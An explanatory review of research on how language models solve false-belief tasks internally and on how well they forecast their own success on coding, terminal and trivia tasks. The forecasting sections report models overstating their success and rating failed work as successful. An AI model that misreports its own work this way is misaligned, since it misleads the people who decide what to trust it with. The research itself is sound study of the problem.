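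All three explanations predict the same score but different computations inside the model. If the model has memorised endings, the parts that produce the answer should be useless outside such stories. If it has parts specialised for reasoning about minds, belief questions should depend on parts that photograph questions don't need. If it has a general method, it should use the same parts for beliefs, photographs and anything else that can become outdated. Researchers can test these predictions in open models by altering the computation while it runs.

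### Attention heads and activation patching

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state at that token, and every layer adds to these numbers. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and takes most of its information from the tokens with high weights. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 heads in all.

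*Activation patching* shows what a component contributes to a model's answer. Researchers save the component's output on one prompt, substitute it for the component's output on a second prompt, and check whether the answer changes. For example, a prompt states that Anna believes the cup is blue, and the model outputs "blue" when asked what colour she thinks it is. If copying one small part of the model's internal state from a "red" version of the prompt changes the answer to "red", that part carried the colour.

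### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, patched every head in Qwen on three kinds of problem. In one belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Alice would look for it on Elm Avenue. In another version she sees Bob move it, so she would look on Juniper Lane. In the photograph stories, somebody photographs the truck before or after the move. The third kind of problem is a few lines of Python code. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list, which keeps its old contents when the program changes `a`, but `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

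The researchers paired prompts that differed in whether the record was out of date, in the answer, or in both. In an example of the first kind, one story has the truck go from Elm to Juniper, and Alice misses the move. In the other, the truck goes from Juniper to Elm, and she sees it. She would go to Elm in both. The researchers then copied a head's output from the second story into the first. If the head carries the answer, the model's answer should stay the same. If it carries the information that Alice is up to date, the model's answer should shift towards Juniper, which is the right answer to neither prompt.

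To measure this, they used the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. A difference of one logit makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as another. If L is a score before the patch and L′ the score after it, a head's effect is

(L′ of predicted answer − L′ of correct answer) − (L of predicted answer − L of correct answer).

A positive number means that the patch moved the model towards the answer the hypothesis predicts.

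Heads in layers 29 to 35 mattered when the pair differed in whether Alice was up to date, and heads in layers 36 to 46 mattered when it differed in the answer. Sahin and colleagues call the first group divergence heads and the second retrieval heads. The two patterns of effects correlated at only 0.21, so the groups overlap little. When both properties changed at once, the sum of the two patterns correlated with the result at 0.98, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the individual patterns. The model seems to determine whether the belief is out of date and then retrieve the old or the new location. Results for Google's Gemma-2-27B were similar.

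The divergence heads were largely the same across the three domains. Their effects on belief prompts correlated at 0.76 with their effects on photograph prompts and at 0.87 with those on Python prompts. If Qwen had relied on the conventions of storytelling, the correlation with photograph prompts should have been the higher of the two.

The same heads could still be doing different things in each domain. To check, the researchers measured the average difference in each of 22 divergence heads' output between outdated and up-to-date prompts, and used it as the direction in which to push that head. They then applied one domain's directions in another domain and compared the shift in the model's preference with the shift that the second domain's own directions produced.

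| Source of the directions | Effect on belief prompts | Effect on photograph prompts | Effect on Python prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Directions from photographs moved belief answers slightly more than directions from beliefs did. When the researchers applied the directions to the wrong heads, the answers barely changed. But some of the other effects were small, so the domains seem to share only part of the signal. The researchers also set the strength of each push using the domain under test, and took only its direction from another domain.

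These percentages describe shifts in preference. In another experiment, the researchers counted changed answers and found few. They added or subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories, at four times its natural size, just before most of the retrieval heads. The heads' attention moved between the old and new locations as predicted. When Alice knew about the move, the model switched to the old location 31% of the time, and when she had missed it, the model switched to the new one 5% of the time. Restoring the heads' original attention reversed 58% of the shift in preference in the first case and 21% in the second. The divergence signal therefore guides retrieval, but a good part of its effect doesn't depend on where these heads attend.

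In the stories, an outdated record always matches the first location mentioned, so a "divergence" head might only encode "first". Using Python programs, the researchers could vary divergence and position separately. In the first set of programs, the heads' outputs followed the difference between a copy of an object and a second name for it (0.85) far more closely than any measure of position (0.21 at most). In a second set, they followed position more closely (0.41 against 0.29), but patching still shifted the answers when both prompts had the answer in the same place.

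### Lookbacks: how the model finds the right word

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the fetching step in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, and the model finds the answer as follows:

1. It labels things by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink.
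2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle beside the label for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it brings their labels to the end of the prompt. They match the pair stored at "beer", and the match retrieves the label "first drink".
4. A second match, on "first drink", retrieves the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each match a *lookback*. Their best evidence comes from copying the model's internal state at the last token from one prompt into another. The first prompt's answer was "tea", the first drink in its story, and the second prompt's answer was "coffee", the second drink in a different story. When they copied the state from a layer after the 56th, the second prompt's answer became "tea". When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", which was right for neither prompt but was the first drink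 in the coffee story. In those layers, the state contained the label for the drink, and the model had not yet retrieved the word.

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses a third lookback to bring in what Carla did, so that Bob also has a belief about the cup. The researchers are less certain what information this lookback carries.

No character in these stories holds a false belief. Bob either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, in which case the correct answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues tested false beliefs using BigToM, an existing set of stories. A smaller number of experiments suggested that the model follows the same steps there, but it encoded the information in different parts of its internal state. The main experiments gave similar results in Qwen2.5-14B and in Llama-3.1-405B, by far the largest model in any of these studies.

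### A shared slot for belief and reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked where a model separates a belief from the facts. Their prompts state both, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

They first searched the internal state at the colour words for a small part that controlled the answer about Anna. In three families of models, the same part controlled the answer about reality 87% to 95% as strongly. The model therefore seems to keep the colour in a general-purpose slot. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal state, perfectly distinguished colour words in the belief sentence from those in the reality sentence. But the part that controlled the answer did not use this distinction, so a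 probe alone would have pointed to the wrong place.

The model separates belief from reality at the end of the question. Given only "The cup is", it usually names the real colour, red. Steele and colleagues copied in a small part of the model's state from a prompt about a belief concerning a different object of a different colour. The answer then became "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, every time, rather than the colour from the other prompt. They call this part a *router* because it selects which stored colour the model reports. A second router selects reality, and neither can do much of what the other does. When they deleted the belief router from the open model OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, while deleting a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

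The model also has to infer some beliefs from what a character saw. If Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red and Carol sees only Anna, Carol should think the cup is blue. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer about 99% of the time. The model nonetheless stored inferred beliefs in much the same slot as stated ones.

In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same researchers compared beliefs with the past, hypothetical situations and paintings, as in "In the painting, the cup is green". A router for one kind of context also worked on the others, with an average effect 71% to 89% of the way from a random intervention to full control. Beliefs were no more separate from hypotheticals than other contexts were. The router for paintings transferred least well, whereas photographs transferred to beliefs best of all in Sahin and colleagues' experiment.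 This may be because a painting can show something that was never true, while a photograph shows how things once were. These models had only about three billion parameters, and the text always stated the belief outright.

### Where the three accounts agree and differ

In all three accounts, the model selects which piece of information to use and then retrieves it, and researchers could copy the selection from one prompt to another without copying the answer. The accounts differ on what the selecting signal specifies: whether a record is out of date (Sahin and colleagues), a particular character and object (Prakash and colleagues), or belief versus reality (Steele and colleagues).

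In a story about one mistaken person, these are equivalent, because "the old location", "Alice's entry" and "the belief" all refer to Elm Avenue. A story in which Alice and Bob each miss a different move would distinguish them, because a signal for "out of date" can't determine whose belief to report. When Rivière and colleagues asked Olmo2 13B about the character who had moved the object, and who therefore knew where it was, the model was more likely to name the old location if the other character had missed the move. An "out of date" signal would produce this error, but they did not look inside the model, so the result only hints at such a signal. They also found that models generally learn to report the plain facts of a scene before they do well on false beliefs, as one would expect if belief answers build on a general ability to track the scene.

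The accounts may describe parts of one process. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal selects the old or the new entry and a lookback fetches it. Steele and colleagues think their router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but say this needs further testing. All three groups worked on versions of Qwen2.5-14B, so the connection could be tested directly by deleting the router and checking whether the divergence heads still affect the answer.

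### Does a general mechanism amount to theory of mind?

The results are evidence against simple memorisation, since memorised story endings would not help a model answer questions about a Python list. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still answer their regular prompts with a template, such as "if the record was made before the change, give the first value". But a template that covers people, photographs and programs is already close to a general method.

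A sceptic can say that a model attributes nothing mental to Alice if it processes her belief the same way as an outdated photograph. This is a stronger objection to the test than to the model. De Haan and colleagues require that no simpler process can explain success on a theory-of-mind task, and tracking outdated records seems to be a simpler process, whether a person or a model uses it. A defender can reply that a false belief is an inaccurate record of the world, and that the task requires only using this record to predict where Alice will go. People also use general-purpose memory when they think about others, and we still say they are thinking about minds.

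The defender seems right that a mechanism doesn't have to be used only for reasoning about minds. But people also hold false beliefs because they misheard or were lied to, and a model couldn't work out those beliefs just by checking for outdated records. Steele and colleagues' prompts allow beliefs of any origin, but only because the text states the belief.

Both sides also face a gap in the evidence, because Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the last token of the prompt. By then, the model may already have worked out from Alice's departure that she couldn't have seen the move. GPT-4 failed at this step, inferring what somebody knows from what she sees, when the containers were transparent, and the step has no counterpart in Python. If models have any mechanism specific to minds, it could well be the one that performs this step. Steele and colleagues showed that answers depend on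 the step but did not locate it in the model. The models that Prakash and colleagues tested also had trouble with it. With three characters, they could still track who had filled what, but none was consistently right once the story specified who could observe whom.

Most of these models have between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are closed to such experiments. The stories are short and typically have a single change. The researchers measured the first token of the answer, so the findings describe models in non-thinking mode. A model that writes out its steps first could reach the answer differently.

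### Beliefs and photographs in the human brain

Psychologists have long given belief and photograph stories to people in brain scanners. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a review of such studies, gives a typical pair. In one story, Julia sees an ice cream van heading for the lake but doesn't see it turn towards the town hall. In the other, she photographs the van by a pond before it moves to the market place. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* reports results from 462 adults without autism. Several regions responded more to the belief stories than to the photograph stories, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain, on both sides.

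The usual interpretation is that people have machinery dedicated to reasoning about minds, which would set them apart from the models. The signals also seem to differ in content. According to a study that Sahin and colleagues cite, activity in the right temporoparietal junction reflects what somebody believes, whether or not it is true. The divergence heads roughly reflect whether a belief is true, whatever its content.

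However, the stories differ in more than whether they involve a mind. As *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* points out, Julia and the reader disagree about where the van is *now*, whereas a photograph from before the move is still a correct record of the past. Some of the extra activity could therefore come from the conflict between two views of the present. Researchers have also disputed whether the right temporoparietal junction serves theory of mind or the redirection of attention. *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind* (Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2009) used high-resolution scans and found evidence for two neighbouring regions, one for each function.

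The scans and the patching experiments also measure different things. A scan shows which regions respond more strongly to beliefs than to photographs, but those regions may still help with photographs. Patching shows which components change the answer. Sahin and colleagues found 49 heads with a statistically significant effect in the belief task and 19 in the photograph task. Some of the difference may come from the stricter threshold for photographs, but some heads may still matter mainly for beliefs.

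*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) applied the scanner comparison to an AI model and found 598 units that responded more to belief questions than to photograph questions. The difference was slight, at 0.15 on a standard scale of selectivity, compared with 0.54 for units that responded more to arithmetic than to stories. This difference doesn't show that the units affect the model's answer. Researchers could test whether they do by patching them.

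## Whether models can forecast their own success

A language model that passes a false-belief test may still judge its own abilities poorly. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models nearly always overestimated how often they would succeed. Their forecasts were usually better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, though sometimes only slightly. Overconfidence and poor discrimination between tasks are separate faults, and they affect the standard scores very differently.

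### Three scores and a worked example

Suppose a model attempts N tasks. For task i it forecasts a probability of success pᵢ, and the outcome oᵢ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration. The researcher sorts the forecasts into bins, so that forecasts of about 70% go together, and compares the average forecast in each bin (p̄ₖ) with the share of its tasks that the model solved (ōₖ). ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin (nₖ):

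ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |p̄ₖ − ōₖ|

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Pick one solved task and one failed task at random, and call their forecasts p⁺ and p⁻. AUROC is the probability that the solved task had the higher forecast, with ties counting half:

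AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻)

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. The score depends only on the order of the forecasts, so subtracting 20 points from every forecast doesn't change it.

Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks, and three forecasters estimate its chance of success on each task. Forecaster A says 80% for every task, and B says 40% for every task. C says 90% for the four tasks the model solves and 70% for the other six.

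| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1 |

C's Brier score, for example, is the average of four squared errors of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and six of (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, which is 2.98/10 ≈ 0.30.

B has the best calibration error and Brier score, but only C, which has the worst calibration error, gives forecasts that help in choosing between tasks. C's forecasts are higher for the tasks the model succeeds at. Suppose each success earns a dollar, each failure costs a dollar, and the model attempts every task with a forecast above 50%. It attempts all ten tasks and loses two dollars using A's or C's forecasts, and attempts none using B's. Someone who has noticed that C's forecasts run too high can raise the threshold to 80%, so that the model attempts only the four good tasks and earns four dollars, which no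 threshold achieves with A's or B's forecasts.

C's fault is therefore easier to repair. Anyone with a record of C's forecasts and results on similar tasks can read "90%" as certain success and "70%" as certain failure, which brings the Brier score to zero. The same repair can only turn A into B. The repair stops working if C's forecasting habits change when the tasks do.

ECE depends on how forecasts are binned. If C's two kinds of forecast fell into a single wide bin, its error would be 0.38 instead of 0.46. The Brier score depends on how hard the tasks are. A model that solves one task in twenty and forecasts 5% every time scores under 0.05, which looks excellent but takes no skill beyond knowing the average.

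### The first experiments, in 2022

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, starting with multiple-choice questions. When the options were labelled with letters, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because the model was biased against that option.

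They then had the model judge its own answers. For example, after the model named the first president of the United States, they showed it that answer in a second prompt and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. *P(True)* is the probability the model gave to (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped on short questions.

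The model estimates P(True) after it has answered, so this is closer to checking than to forecasting. Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to forecast from the question alone by estimating *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know" the answer. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If it was right 20 times, they put the question in the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and ten times labelled "I don't know". On new trivia questions, the model's forecasts were very well calibrated.

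How far this carried over to other kinds of question depends on the score used. The table compares a model that learned P(IK) from trivia only with one that learned it from the first four kinds of question. Neither model trained on the school mathematics problems.

| Kind of question | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four kinds | Brier, four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
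| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained model's ability to rank questions carried over in part to other tasks, but its calibration mostly didn't. On arithmetic, it resembled forecaster C, ranking the problems very well but putting its forecasts at the wrong level. When it had to supply the last word of a passage, it gave low forecasts to almost everything and would have scored better by always saying 50%. The Brier score of 0.200 for school mathematics makes its forecasts look better than they were, as Kadavath and colleagues warn, because the model failed most of those problems and gave them low forecasts anyway.

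P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the model's P(IK) training had not included source documents. Hints for mathematics problems also raised P(IK), even misleading ones, though these raised it less than good hints did.

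These models were mostly underconfident on new kinds of question, whereas later studies report overconfidence. Two differences between the studies may explain this. First, Kadavath and colleagues mainly tested models that had only learned to predict text. The models they tested that had also learned from human feedback gave probabilities that were far too extreme, though flattening them all by the same factor largely fixed this. Second, they read probabilities directly from the model's output or from a component trained for the purpose, whereas later studies usually have the model write down a percentage.

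### Coding tasks and paid contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks. Each model read a task and estimated, as a percentage, its chance of solving it in one attempt. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake". The model then attempted the task in a separate conversation. The researchers turned thinking off because a model that can think before it forecasts may solve the task first.

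Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would succeed at and which they would fail. Newer and more capable Llama and GPT models did no better than older ones. Claude models became less overconfident and better at telling successes from failures with each step up in general ability, but most of them were still worse at telling the two apart than several of the Llama and GPT models.

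A second experiment attached money to the forecasts. A model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each one. It earned a dollar for every accepted task it completed and lost a dollar for every one it failed. It could see the results of earlier contracts. The researchers chose tasks so that the model would fail half of them. Accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while a model that predicted its results perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

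GPT-4.1 accepted about as many contracts at the end as at the beginning, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. It now required a higher forecast before accepting, the same adjustment that helps forecaster C. Its forecasts fell only a little and were still too high, and it was no better at distinguishing the tasks it would complete from those it would fail. No model fully lost its overconfidence, even after seeing that it had failed half the time.

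A simple cutoff on the stated probability predicted almost every decision to accept or decline. In the false-belief games, some models described a belief and then did not act on it. Here, the models acted on forecasts that were wrong. However, each model wrote its percentage and its decision on the same line, so it could read the percentage before producing the decision, which would make the two agree more than they might otherwise.

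Barkan and colleagues expected forecasts to improve once a model had started work, and tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported fault in a real software project. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could take up to 70 actions per task, such as running a command, and gave a new forecast after each one. On average, the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination rose at first, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence gradually rose on the tasks they were failing. Four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after finishing than after their first action. Models in thinking mode did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

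### Agents that judge finished work

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models as agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to about four files. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, and again after seeing the finished patch, the set of proposed changes. This copy could read the project's files but not run code.

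| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after seeing the patch | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after seeing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The most striking gap comes from Gemini's review of finished patches, where it estimated a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. Its estimates before attempting the tasks averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary with task difficulty.

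All three models were slightly worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones after seeing the patch. With only 100 tasks, the difference isn't statistically significant for any one model. GPT's score of 0.62, for example, has a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what is difficult about the task. Before one attempt, the estimating model correctly named the main risk, a setting whose exact name it couldn't look up, and gave a 45% chance of success. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

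They also asked for estimates while the work was under way. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. It solved 27% of the tasks, so it went from overconfident to underconfident. The estimates fell about as much for the attempts that succeeded as for those that failed, and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, so Claude wasn't getting better at telling which attempts would succeed. It was moving from forecaster A towards forecaster B. Barkan and colleagues had found the opposite trend in Claude Sonnet models, whose confidence rose as they worked. The two results needn't conflict, because in that study the model doing the work gave the forecast, while here a second copy monitored the work and had instructions to watch for signs of confusion.

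#### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues' simplest remedy was to tell the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and correctly gave the fix only a 25% chance.

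For GPT, though, the instruction lowered the estimates by 11 points on successful patches and 12 points on failed ones, so they separated the two hardly any better than before. A statistical correction that maps stated estimates onto observed success rates calibrated the estimates far better, bringing GPT's ECE down to 0.01, but it can't improve discrimination either. Even with that low error, GPT's estimates barely distinguished successful patches from failed ones. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered the estimates more on failed patches than on successful ones, which suggests a real gain, but again the sample is too small to be sure.

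#### Terminal tasks in 2026

Newer models also overestimate their success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, and two small nine-billion-parameter models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. The models attempted tasks in a computer terminal, such as configuring a server, and forecast their success from the task description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, the figures were 15, 24 and 41.

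Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are worse at anticipating success. The small models did get worse forecasting scores, but the models' forecasts differed much less than their results. On the easier benchmark, the three average forecasts were about 86%, 77% and 80%, while actual success rates on a single attempt were 73%, 55% and 42%. GLM-5.2 came closest to its forecast largely because it solved more tasks. Its Brier score was 0.21, slightly worse than the score of about 0.20 that a forecaster would get by predicting a 73% chance of success for every task.

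GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of completing a task involving login tokens. Out of 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so its forecasts can sometimes reflect a task's difficulty. But when it reviewed those attempts afterwards, it rated 31 of them successful. As with the patch that raised an estimate from 45% to 82%, the model's estimate was higher after it saw the finished work than when it had only the task description.

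### Training an agent to expect failure

If overconfidence comes from how developers train models, a different reward might reduce it. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to state its confidence at every step of household tasks, text adventures and online shopping, all simulated in text. The standard reward was one minus the squared error of the Brier score. If the true chance of success is p and the model states c, its expected reward is

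1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The model controls only the last term, which is zero when c = p, so honest forecasts score best on average. Forecasting 80% when the true chance is 40% lowers the average score by (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16, the gap between forecasters A and B.

Hathidara first trained the model on recorded attempts. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 in text adventures and from 0.46 to 0.85 in the shop. But failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step predicts failure whatever the model knows about itself. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained model on household tasks and in text adventures. After statistically removing the effect of both, Hathidara still found AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with roughly chance before training, so step number and output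 length don't explain all of the improvement.

In a further experiment, the model trained on household tasks while carrying them out. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model solved as many tasks as before. Discrimination in the first few steps improved by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 for a control that rewarded only the correct format. The trained model could identify from the start which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. This would be expected if it had learned to recognise hard tasks. Its forecasts are therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to delegate than for deciding when to interrupt an attempt.

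### Information that the forecast leaves out

A model may have the information for a good forecast even when it gives a poor one. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for that information with probes, the simple classifiers that Steele and colleagues used to study beliefs. They recorded the internal state of six open models at the last word of a question, before the model began its answer. They then averaged the states for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and drew a line from one average to the other. The probe's forecast for a new question is based on how far along this line the model's state falls.

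They compared the probe with the model's stated percentage confidence and with an outside predictor. The outside predictor used only the text of each question and learned from the model's record which questions the model tended to get right. They trained both the probe and the outside predictor on trivia, then tested their forecasts on other subjects. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

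| Test questions | Stated confidence | Outside predictor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| School mathematics | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The probe predicted success better than stated confidence did in nearly every comparison. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 and the probe 0.84. The stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 on four of the six sets, as it would if the model gave nearly the same percentage to every question.

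The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on thousands of examples of the model's right and wrong answers, while the model had no such record when it stated a percentage. The advantage may not be large, since 160 examples were enough to train a fairly good probe. Even so, the result shows that the model contains the information, not that it uses it when asked for a forecast.

On trivia, the outside predictor did best for five of the six models, without access to their internals. Trivia questions evidently carry visible signs of difficulty. Those signs didn't transfer to arithmetic, where the same predictor did worse than chance. The probe transferred much better, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take as evidence that it detects something about the model's own competence.

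No method worked on school mathematics. But in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probes trained on mathematics and coding problems predicted success on them before the model started writing, and far better than the length or wording of the question did. A model may therefore hold information about whether it will get a calculation right before it begins, but the signal for mathematics may differ from the one for trivia.

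The same gap appears when a model should decline to answer. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy when answerable and unanswerable questions counted equally. The model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

### Guessing and calibration

Whether a model declines to answer is the subject of a widely quoted benchmark, and people often read its results as a measure of calibration. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult factual questions to models without access to the web. The prompt told each model to answer only if it was confident, since it would be better to abstain than to be wrong. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is

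incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The metric is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, including abstentions and partial answers. "Guessing rate" describes it better, and it differs from calibration in two ways.

First, the model never states a probability. It only decides whether to answer, which depends on both its confidence and the confidence it requires before answering. A model that is 60% confident in each of its answers and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. If its threshold for answering is 60% or lower, it will answer everything and have a guessing rate of 100%, because it abstains on none of the questions it gets wrong. If the threshold is higher, it will answer nothing and have a guessing rate of zero, even though its knowledge and calibration are the same. The benchmark's main score adds a point for each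 right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so this model would score better by answering.

Second, the guessing rate leaves out correct answers, so a model with a lower rate can still be wrong more often when it answers. In the 2025 results, Grok 4 got 39% of the questions right and had a guessing rate of 64%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and had a rate of 26%. Grok therefore gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions, so roughly half of its answers were right. Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones per 100 questions, so about 42% of its answers were right.

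The latest figures also need careful reading. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models could already answer, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest guessing rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, but it is a tiny model and presumably abstains on many questions it can't answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it answered about 12% wrongly. It failed to give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, and 12 out of 21 is a guessing rate of roughly 57%. The model with the best overall score therefore has a high guessing rate, even though nearly nine in ten of the answers it gives are correct.

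The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Both models were tested at maximum effort on the earlier version of the test. A drop that large means the newer model abstains far more often when it doesn't know the answer. It could have learned to recognise when it doesn't know, or it could have recognised this all along and learned to say so. The results with probes suggest that the second explanation is possible. To distinguish between the two, researchers would have to ask for a probability on every question, including those the model would otherwise decline to answer.

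### What else a forecast can rest on

A model can do well at distinguishing the tasks it will complete from those it will fail without using any knowledge of itself, because some tasks look hard to anyone. A programmer who had never used the model could predict that it is more likely to succeed at changing one line than at redesigning a database. Training data also contains a great deal about which problems people and other models find difficult.

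In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, a model could have got a perfect score just by judging correctly how hard each task was for models in general. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one of them had failed. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether models know their own limits, though it is a good test of whether they make sensible decisions.

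The outside predictor on trivia and the step counter in Hathidara's experiment show that simple cues can match or beat a model's own forecasts. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B also seem to have judged the login task rather than their own ability, since both forecast an 88% chance of success, which was about right for one and far too high for the other.

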